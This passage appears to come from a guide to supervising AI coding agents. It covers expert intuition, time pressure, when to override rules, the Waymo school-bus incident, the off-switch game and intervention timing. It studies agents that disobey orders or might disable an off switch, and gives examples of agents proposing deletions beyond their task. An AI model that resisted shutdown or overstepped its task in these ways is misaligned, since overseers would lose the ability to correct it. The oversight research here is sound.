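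Recognizing familiar patterns also helps people notice when a situation does not fit them. One commander led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues concluded that he had noticed that the fire did not match the pattern of a normal house fire.

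A supervisor can use the same method on a request to delete temporary files. The supervisor recognises a routine clean-up, imagines the command running, and checks for any effect that does not belong in a clean-up. If something does not fit, the supervisor can stop the action before working out why, as the commander did.

The study explains how experts decide quickly but does not measure how often they are right. Klein and colleagues found errors of judgment in some of the incidents. They also relied on commanders' memories and did not formally test whether different researchers would classify the same decision the same way.

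Recognition was less useful when the commanders lacked experience. A fire at an oil pumping station took a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had faced. Recognition accounted for only 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. Officers made many of the rest in groups, over several hours, and eventually brought in consultants.

### When to trust an intuition

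Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein studied its successes. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before blood tests confirm it, because the early signs are real and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because prices already reflect any reliable public information.

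Supervisors of coding agents only partly meet the conditions. A command usually does the same thing each time, which provides some regularity. But whether it is harmful depends on whose files it touches and what the user wanted. A new version of an agent may also make different mistakes.

Feedback is a bigger problem. The supervisor in the running example gets plenty of practice at approving requests, but sees only 2.4 harmful ones a day. At a catch rate of 17 percent, they would recognise about two a week. A mistaken approval may cause no visible damage for months. After a mistaken refusal, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so the supervisor may never learn that the original action was harmless.

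Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can be expert in one part of a job and not in another. A developer who has often seen bad plans lead to failed tests may have good intuitions about plans, but not about whether an unfamiliar command leaks a password. The developer may feel equally confident about both, because people cannot tell from how confident they feel whether an intuition comes from skill.

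A sense that something is wrong deserves more weight than a sense that everything is fine. Experts are good at noticing when a case does not fit a familiar pattern. Feeling no concern is weaker evidence, because a supervisor who lacks the skill or has stopped paying attention would feel the same.

### When to stop and think

In 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The US Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. As part of it, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, developed a "quick test" for whether to act on a first impression or examine it further. An officer should probably act at once unless all three of these conditions hold:

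1. The risk from delay is acceptable.
2. A mistake would be costly.
3. The situation is unfamiliar or doubtful in some way.

Experienced officers applied these conditions differently from less experienced ones. Less experienced officers were ready to shoot as soon as their ship was within the official range of an aircraft's weapons. Experienced officers considered how close such aircraft had actually come before firing in the past, and decided in advance what would make them respond. This gave them more time to think. They also gave more weight to long-term consequences, such as an international incident, and were quicker to notice when an aircraft's behavior fitted neither a routine patrol nor an attack.

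An officer who has time to think builds a story around the first impression. The story includes what should already have happened, and what should happen next, if the impression is right. The officer then compares it with the evidence. In the Gulf of Sidra, an unidentified aircraft appeared close to an American ship, ignored a radio warning and began to circle. An officer suspected an attack, but could explain the circling only by supposing that the aircraft's radar had broken. The captain thought it was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, making a poor attempt at the triangular path that identified returning planes. Both stories depended on broken equipment, but an attacker was unlikely to circle in plain view. The captain correctly judged the aircraft friendly, but kept weapons ready in case he was wrong.

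Cohen and colleagues also taught officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown their conclusion to be wrong, and to explain how that could be true despite the evidence. The officers then assume that this explanation is wrong too and look for another. The exercise takes a few minutes, so it suits a doubtful request or a plan better than a routine command. Kahneman and Klein recommend a similar method for plans, called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and spends two minutes writing down why.

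Two experiments tested the training. In the first, 40 naval officers received 90 minutes of training and 20 others attended unrelated sessions. In the second, 35 officers from several services took a test before and after a longer version of the training, with no comparison group. Each test used a simulated naval scenario that paused three times for questions.

Trained officers found more evidence against a given interpretation. In the first experiment, they named 1.4 pieces per pause, compared with 0.9 for untrained officers. In the second, the number rose from 1.6 to 2.6. Their confidence did not fall, and in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found the same with Army officers.

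The evidence that training improves verdicts is less consistent. Each experiment used two scenarios, and accuracy improved in only one of them. In that scenario, 77 percent of trained officers in the first experiment agreed with the assessment of an expert, the retired officer who had designed the scenarios, compared with 43 percent of the others. In the second experiment, agreement rose from 60 to 81 percent. The officers answered while the action was paused, so the results do not show that they would think as carefully with an aircraft approaching.

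The first condition usually holds when a supervisor must approve a coding agent's action before it runs (management by consent), but it may not hold when the supervisor has only 15 seconds to veto the action.

The quick test need not take more time overall. Suppose the supervisor in the running example spends 25 seconds on nine requests out of ten and nearly three minutes on the tenth. The average is still 40 seconds, and the mean wait would rise only from 80 seconds to about 91, according to the standard formula for such queues.

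### Four questions for one request

A supervisor can apply these ideas by asking four questions about each request:

1. What will change?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. Did anyone ask for it?
4. What is odd about it?

The first two establish how serious a mistake would be, and the last two establish whether the case is doubtful. This checklist is a proposal based on the research above and has not been tested.

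Suppose three of the ten agents send requests within a few minutes of each other. The first is fixing an error in how a program handles dates and asks to delete a folder of generated files it created ten minutes ago. The second was told to speed up a sales report and asks to remove a column from the live customer database. The third was told to remove old test files from a shared folder and asks to delete 212 files whose names contain "test".

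| | Generated files | Database column | 212 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What will change?** | One temporary folder | Live customer data | A folder other people use |
| **Can anyone undo it?** | Yes, in two minutes | Only from last night's backup | 180 files have a saved copy, 32 do not |
| **Did anyone ask for it?** | It is a normal part of the task | No | Yes, in general terms |
| **What is odd?** | Nothing | A faster report should not require deleting data | Someone changed several of the files this morning |
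| **Verdict** | Approve | Refuse | Stop and think |

The supervisor can decide the first two quickly. A mistake about the temporary folder would lose two minutes. A mistake about the database would be serious, but the action almost certainly goes beyond what the user asked for. The supervisor can refuse it and ask the agent to explain why the column has to be removed, or to try the change on a copy.

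The third request meets all three conditions of the quick test. The agent can wait, 32 files would be permanently lost, and the recent changes are hard to reconcile with the description "old test files". The supervisor imagines that the crystal ball has shown that some of these are not test files, and asks how they could be on the list. One answer is that the agent's search for "test" also picked up files such as "latest-prices", because "latest" contains "test". The supervisor refuses the request and tells the agent to delete only files in the test folder that nobody has changed this year.

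With practice, a supervisor could start answering the four questions by habit, without looking at the request. The fourth is probably the hardest to answer that way, because its answer must include something specific to the case.

### Advice under time pressure

A request for approval is also advice, since the agent proposes an action it has already judged suitable. Time pressure can make people more likely to follow bad advice.

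Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using puzzles in which people followed a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some people saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it.

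In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a timer and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The table shows the results without and with the timer. Choosing the second-best medicine earned half marks for accuracy, and "poor advice" includes second-best and wrong recommendations.

| AI recommendation | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
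| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Advice helped people under time pressure because the AI was right more often than not. Those who saw the advice alongside the puzzle worked almost twice as fast with the timer as without it, and lost only three points of accuracy. But with the timer they also followed poor advice much more often. A supervisor's main job is to catch an agent's rare, serious mistakes, so a supervisor could become much less useful even if average accuracy stayed high.

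An earlier experiment with 159 people had a less clear result. The timer was on for some five-minute blocks and off for others. People followed 51 percent of the poor advice without the timer and 56 percent with it, a difference that could easily have been chance. One reason for the unclear result is that people who had worked with the timer kept up the same pace after it disappeared. A supervisor who has rushed through a backlog might likewise keep rushing once the queue is short again.

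Other research suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on which stage of the decision is rushed. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Cao, Gomez and Huang studied people who gave a first answer before seeing the AI's. According to Swaroop and colleagues, less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but less time to reconsider usually made people rely on the AI less, perhaps because they kept their first answer. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues found that when people saw the AI's recommendation from the start, giving them more time made them less likely to stay anchored to it.

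People may not notice that time pressure is affecting them. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, average reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a 0-to-1 scale under time pressure. Average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. These are simple averages over 280 decisions in each condition, so the increase in reliance is only suggestive.

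### Whether making people pause helps

Asking people for a first answer makes them engage with the problem before they see the advice. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure followed 44 percent of poor advice when they had to answer first, compared with 59 percent when they saw the advice from the start. Simply slowing people down, by contrast, did not help in the visual search experiments described earlier.

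Answering first also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. If it added 14 seconds to every request in the running example, utilisation would rise from 67 to 90 percent and the mean wait from 80 seconds to about eight minutes. Swaroop and colleagues suggest using it selectively. Among people who tended to follow poor advice, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent. It gave them little benefit on easy puzzles, and for everyone else it mostly took longer. The analysis was exploratory, so the exact gain is uncertain.

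In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one of three experiments, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw the advice alongside the photographs, but they also ignored more correct advice, which is a further drawback. Overall performance did not differ significantly in any of the experiments.

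Asking the supervisor for a first verdict still makes sense for a few serious requests, because ignoring good advice does less harm in supervision if it leads only to a needless refusal and a retry. The program could show the action but hide the agent's reasons until the supervisor has recorded that verdict.

### What a request should show

The agent that wants to delete 212 files could word its request in different ways. An uninformative version would be "Run the clean-up script to remove stale test files?" A more useful one would be:

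> This request would delete 212 files from the shared data folder. Of these, 32 have no saved copy. Nine do not appear to be test files, including "latest-prices", which someone changed this morning. Your instruction was "remove the old test files". Nothing will happen until you answer.

The second version starts with what will change. Where possible, a program should work this out from a trial run like those described earlier, since the agent's own description may repeat the mistake that led to the request. Quoting the user's instruction makes it easier to see whether anyone asked for the action.

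It also shows the evidence against approving. In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, untrained officers found only about one piece of conflicting evidence at each pause, even when specifically asked for it. A supervisor with 40 seconds is unlikely to do better without help. A program could flag unusual features, such as recent changes by other people, but if it flagged every request, supervisors would soon be as used to the flags as to the prompt itself.

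The request leaves out reassuring words such as "safe" and "routine". Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even when the information is poor. A weak case could therefore seem strong if the agent repeats the same assumption in several sentences. Explanations had mixed results in experiments reviewed by Kokje and colleagues, and some made people more likely to accept wrong advice. An explanation the supervisor can check, such as a list of the nine unusual files, is more useful.

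The answers available to the supervisor also matter. If the only options are "approve" and "refuse", the supervisor has to either accept nine doubtful deletions or block 203 that are probably fine. A third option, to delete only the files that are clearly old tests, would avoid that choice.

If there is a real deadline, the request should state how long the supervisor has and what will happen if no answer comes. Otherwise, it is better to leave out a countdown. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people followed more bad advice when they saw a timer, even though it only recommended a pace. These suggestions about wording are inferences from research on related decisions, so a company should test them by comparing catch rates and false alarms across different versions of the request.

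## When to override a decision the agent made by rule

Agents and the automatic checks that screen their actions often decide by applying a rule. Research comparing expert judgment with formulas suggests that when a supervisor disagrees with the rule, the rule is usually the better choice, unless the supervisor knows something it leaves out.

### The broken-leg problem

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. He also gave an example of when to disregard a formula. If a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard that prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

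A supervisor of coding agents can face the same situation. Suppose an agent follows a rule to delete any code branch that nobody has changed for 90 days. The supervisor knows that one of these branches belongs to a colleague who has been on leave for four months and plans to finish the work on Monday. The rule uses only the date of the last change, so the supervisor should stop the agent from deleting this branch.

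The case for overriding is much weaker if the branch only looks important to the supervisor, because plenty of branches that nobody needs would look important too.

### How often the supervisor is right

Suppose the rule is right 95 percent of the time and a hurried supervisor 80 percent. There are two options, and the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the rule's. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

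- Supervisor right, rule wrong: 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of cases
- Rule right, supervisor wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases

The rule and the supervisor therefore disagree in 23 percent of cases, and the supervisor is right in only 17 percent of those (4/23). A supervisor who overrode the rule every time they disagreed would cut accuracy from 95 to 80 percent.

Now suppose the supervisor knows a relevant fact that the rule does not use, and the rule is right in only 30 percent of such cases. The supervisor is right and the rule wrong in 0.80 × 0.70 = 56 percent of these cases, and the reverse is true in 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 percent. When the two disagree, the supervisor is now right 90 percent of the time.

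The supervisor is 80 percent accurate in both calculations. Only the rule's accuracy has changed, so how sure the supervisor feels is a poor guide to whether to override. It is more useful to ask what the rule did not take into account.

Even well-chosen overrides may improve accuracy only slightly. If such facts turn up in 2 percent of cases, a supervisor who uses their own judgment only in those cases raises overall accuracy from 95 to 96 percent. Also using it in another 6 percent of cases, where no such fact exists, would bring accuracy back down to 95 percent.

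Overriding the rule is less likely to be correct when the supervisor tends to make the same mistakes. If both are wrong in three cases out of 100, instead of the one in 100 that chance would produce, the supervisor is right in only 11 percent of their disagreements. Such overlap is a realistic concern, since Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the automatic check.

### Weighing the harm of a wrong override

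An override can be worthwhile even if it is probably wrong. Let G be the gain if the override is right, H the harm if it is wrong, and p the chance that it is right. Overriding is better on average if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means:

p > H/(G + H)

In the earlier example, a harmful action costs $2,000 and wrongly blocking a harmless one costs $5. The third row below adds an invented case in which an outage will cost $2,000 unless an agent makes a repair that could itself do $500 of damage.

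| Override | Gain if right | Harm if wrong | Override if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an action the check allowed | $2,000 | $5 | 0.25% |
| Allow an action the check blocked | $5 | $2,000 | 99.75% |
| Allow a blocked repair during an outage | $2,000 | $500 | 20% |

A supervisor therefore needs very little confidence to stop an agent but a great deal to release it from a safety rule. One who is right 90 percent of the time, as in the broken-leg calculation, is easily reliable enough to stop an action, but not to allow one that a safety rule blocks, unless blocking it would also do serious damage.

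The 17 percent figure is an average over disagreements in both directions, and it can mislead when harm is rare. In the running example, only about one in 1,900 of the actions that the check allows is harmful. Suppose the supervisor feels uneasy about 80 percent of harmful actions and 20 percent of harmless ones. An action that causes this unease has about a 0.2 percent chance of being harmful, just below the threshold for stopping it. A more specific warning sign, 20 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones, would raise the chance to about 1 percent and justify a refusal.

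The bar for releasing a flagged action is a 99.75 percent chance that it is harmless. Of the actions that the check flags, 11 out of 12 are harmless, and if the same supervisor looks at one and feels no unease, the chance rises to about 98 percent. The check probably made a mistake in that case, but the action still doesn't meet the bar, and letting the agent find another way costs only $5.

A supervisor can reduce the certainty needed for an override by first limiting the possible damage. If a fresh backup reduces the loss from $2,000 to $20, the supervisor needs to be only 80 percent sure instead of 99.75 percent. Making the backup may take less time than reaching the higher certainty.

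### What happened when people overrode formulas

Studies of hiring, bail and sales forecasting have measured whether people make good exceptions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Staff turnover was a serious problem, with a median stay of 99 days. Workers hired after the firms adopted the test stayed about 25 percent longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

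The researchers then looked at 445 managers and counted an exception whenever one of them hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

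Hoffman and colleagues also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the manager passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over green-rated applicants stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4 percent longer than the yellows, though the second estimate is imprecise. The exceptions did not produce noticeably more per hour, so managers do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for faster work.

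The study was observational, and the researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. But the pattern persisted in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Bail decisions are a closer parallel to supervision under time pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations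 to detain.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because more defendants are free, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, they could estimate this roughly from what similar defendants did after more lenient judges released them.

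On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The more and less successful judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar years of experience, although the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm left out. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another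 defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

An employer therefore can't identify good supervisors by counting their overrides. Looking at outcomes may not identify them either, since Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who were successful but generally couldn't reliably tell which ones. Their evidence about why some judges did better is only suggestive.

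Overrides towards caution may work better. Assamidanov and Powell (2023) found in *Striking a Balance* that parolees reoffended less when parole officers chose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended. This does not prove that the officers picked the right people, because closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone.

Sales forecasters override far more often than judges do. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust a computer's prediction of demand. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) reports that planners at four such companies adjusted 75 percent of more than 60,000 forecasts. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction,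 which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

Large adjustments may have done better because planners made them when they knew something important, such as the loss of a major customer. A small adjustment is more likely to reflect a vague impression. The OTexts textbook chapter *Judgmental adjustments* advises forecasters to adjust only when they have important information that the model lacks. It warns against correcting for patterns that the model seems to have missed, because people tend to see patterns in random variation.

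People also count the same information twice. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes research in which planners changed roughly 5 percent of an AI system's forecasts, and only half of their changes improved the result. The planners tended to adjust for weather or a discount that the system had already accounted for. A supervisor can avoid this mistake only if the screen shows which facts the rule used.

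Some evidence from forecasting supports human adjustment. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for just over half of products. In a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found that letting merchants adjust forecasts raised profits by 4.92 percent compared with automation alone. The merchants changed a forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated what to stock. Supervisors of coding agents can do something similar by telling the automatic check whose files are off limits, instead of overruling its decisions one by one.

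These results may not apply to every rule an agent follows. The hiring test and the bail algorithm were based on the outcomes of many past cases, but a developer may write an agent's rule in five minutes and never test it. We have no reason to assume that such a rule is right 95 percent of the time.

### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

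The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The Waymo car, coming the other way with nobody inside, stopped first. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

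The assistant did not take control of the car, but the answer released it from a safety rule. A correct "No" would have saved perhaps a minute of waiting, while a wrong one could have led to a child's death. If wrongly passing a bus is on average 1,000 times as harmful as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only if the chance that the signals are off is above 99.9 percent.

A single answer is unlikely to provide that much certainty. Suppose the car's software put the chance that the signals were on at 95 percent. If an assistant who is right 80 percent of the time answered "No", the chance that they were off would be only 17 percent. The same answer from an assistant who is right 99 percent of the time would raise it only to 84 percent. Even if the software put the chance at 50 percent, the assistant would have to be wrong less than once in 1,000 answers to provide that certainty. The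 real figures are not public, but an error rate that is reasonable for most questions could be far too high for this one.

There is also no sign that the assistant had an equivalent of the broken leg, a fact that the car lacked. The assistant was judging the same scene from a distance. A person may still interpret a picture better than software does, which is a good reason to ask one.

The wording of the question may have made a mistake more likely, because "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant could not see them. Two separate questions and a "can't tell" option would remove the ambiguity. The car had already stopped, so it could have waited for a second opinion or for the bus to fold in its stop arms.

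The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. The assistant's mistake is probably not the whole problem, because Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 over a defect that could lead cars to pass school buses after slowing or stopping. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

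The threshold can also apply to a whole fleet. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Koopman reports that Waymo refused. Halting a fleet for several hours a day is much more disruptive than making one car wait, so the threshold is higher, but repeated violations are also much stronger evidence than one assistant's doubt.

Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion. His office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, because the car followed unsafe advice. The assurance means little unless the car can judge when a person's answer is less reliable than its own assessment.

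### When an agent should defer to a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this question from the agent's side. It models an agent whose goal is to do what is best for a person but which is not sure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

If the person never makes mistakes, the agent has no reason to avoid asking. The person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, and both outcomes serve the agent's goal. If the person does make mistakes, the agent has to weigh them against its own uncertainty. For example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

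Suppose a good action is worth 10 units to the user, a bad one is worth −20, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent is 80 percent sure that an action is good, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 units on average. Asking a supervisor who is wrong 20 percent of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 units, so the agent should ask. The table shows how this changes as the agent becomes more confident.

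| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a perfect supervisor | Ask a supervisor who is wrong 20% of the time | Asking is better if the supervisor is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 33% of the time |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 18% of the time |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 4% of the time |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general condition for cases where the agent's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Deferring is better if:

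σ² × s > |μ| × c

Here c is the chance that the person will reverse the agent's best guess. The sensitivity s measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action when it is slightly more valuable, averaged over the agent's beliefs. The agent has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and when the person's decisions closely follow what an action is worth. A completely certain agent will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes.

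Later work found similar results under broader assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covered any pattern of beliefs and human error and showed that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that, when people make mistakes, an agent will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

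In the original model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Approval fatigue makes this doubtful for a supervisor who has answered dozens of prompts. Suppose the supervisor stops only 5 percent of bad actions and wrongly refuses 1 percent of good ones. Asking is then worth 4.12 units to the agent that is 80 percent sure, compared with 4 for acting at once. Even a short delay could cancel that gain, so the agent has almost no reason to ask an inattentive supervisor.

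### Disobedience and incomplete models

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that receives an order at each step, infers from past orders what the person wants, and then chooses its own action. The paper proves that if the agent's model of the person is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the best such agent does better than one that always obeys. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the agent eventually gains from disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

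The proof depends on the model being correct. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some features the person cared about out of the agent's model. The agent then disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the agent became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

The broken-leg problem also occurs when an agent's model is missing a feature. If a coding agent's model doesn't include who owns a file, a refusal to delete a colleague's work looks like a mistake. The agent may become more confident that it should ignore such refusals, when it should conclude that its model is missing something.

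Milli and colleagues proposed a test of whether an agent should keep obeying orders. The agent obeys its first ten orders regardless, while checking how often its model would have led it to follow a person's first order. With the learning method they recommend, a sound model should nearly always do so. If it often does not, the model is probably missing something and the agent should keep obeying. In simulations, agents that used this test did better when features were missing and no worse when none were. They concluded that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

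A test of this kind still relies on the agent to check itself. Both models also assume that the agent is trying to do what the person wants. If its goals are wrong, a calculation based on them can't show when it should submit to correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. An agent with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. These are good reasons to build an off switch that works whether or not the agent agrees.

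Defenders of disobedience can reply that an agent that always obeys will also obey mistakes, as the car in Austin did. But obeying an order to stop is different from obeying permission to go. In the off-switch game, a wrong stop loses the whole value of a good action, while in practice the supervisor can often restart the agent a few minutes later. If a wrong stop loses only half a unit in the earlier example, even the agent that is 98 percent sure gets 9.6 units from asking the supervisor who is wrong 20 percent of the time, and 9.4 from acting at once. Asking remains better as long as the supervisor is wrong less than about 45 percent of the time.

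An agent should obey an order to stop whenever stopping is safe and easy to reverse, but treat permission to break a safety rule as advice to check against its own evidence. However, a car that can refuse to move might block an ambulance, as some Waymo cars did during the San Francisco power cut. Someone must be able to insist that it move, but the system could require that person to give a specific reason or get a second person to confirm the order.

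### Grounds for an override

The grounds below can justify an override. A supervisor who releases an agent from a safety rule also needs to be nearly certain, unless they can limit the damage or unless keeping the rule would itself do serious harm.

- The supervisor knows a specific fact that the rule does not use and that would change the result, such as a colleague's return from leave.
- The rule worked from wrong information, such as a list of "test" files that included "latest-prices".
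- The people who wrote the rule did not plan for the situation, such as a power cut across a whole city.
- There is a concrete sign of harm, and the agent can easily try again if it turns out to be a false alarm. This justifies only stopping an agent, even when the sign is probably misleading.

These grounds are not enough by themselves:

- The case feels different, but the supervisor cannot say why. This may justify a pause to look further.
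- The supervisor wants to allow for something that the rule already takes into account.
- A similar-looking case recently went badly wrong.
- The supervisor is confident or has many years of experience.
- The queue is long, or other people are ignoring the rule.

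## Stepping in while an agent is running

A supervisor who overrides a system is responding to a decision they can already see. When an agent is halfway through a task, there is often no such decision, and the supervisor has to notice without being asked that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. Recognising the problem and acting on it both take time, so the harm may happen before the supervisor can intervene.

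### The time budget

An intervention prevents harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose the supervisor in the running example lets the ten agents work without approval and briefly checks each one every five minutes. One agent starts overwriting customer records, and after two minutes nobody will be able to restore them. The table compares these checks with an alarm that sounds when the overwriting starts.

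| | Rounds every five minutes | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 150 s on average, 300 s at worst | 5 s |
| Understand | 30 s | 30 s |
| Decide | 10 s | 10 s |
| Act | 5 s | 5 s |
| **Total** | **195 s on average, 345 s at worst** | **50 s** |

A supervisor on rounds has a one in four chance of reaching the agent within 75 seconds, which is the limit if 45 seconds are to remain for the other steps. The alarm saves nearly two and a half minutes, while a faster stop button would save at most five seconds.

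On 1 August 2012, a faulty update made the trading firm Knight Capital's software send millions of unwanted orders to the US stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. If they had first cut the software off from the market, they would have had time to find the fault.

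Understanding can take longest when the only evidence is a log. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeover time most often in automated driving, where a car may ask its driver to take the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared average takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers typically needed a few seconds. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

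An average is a poor basis for a deadline. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang caution that some individuals took much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The participants also knew they were in an experiment. In the studies, conditions with longer average times also had more variation. If a supervisor's response to an alarm takes 50 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 25 seconds, and the times follow a bell curve, 34 percent of responses will miss a 60-second deadline. Missing only one in 100 would require a deadline of 108 seconds.

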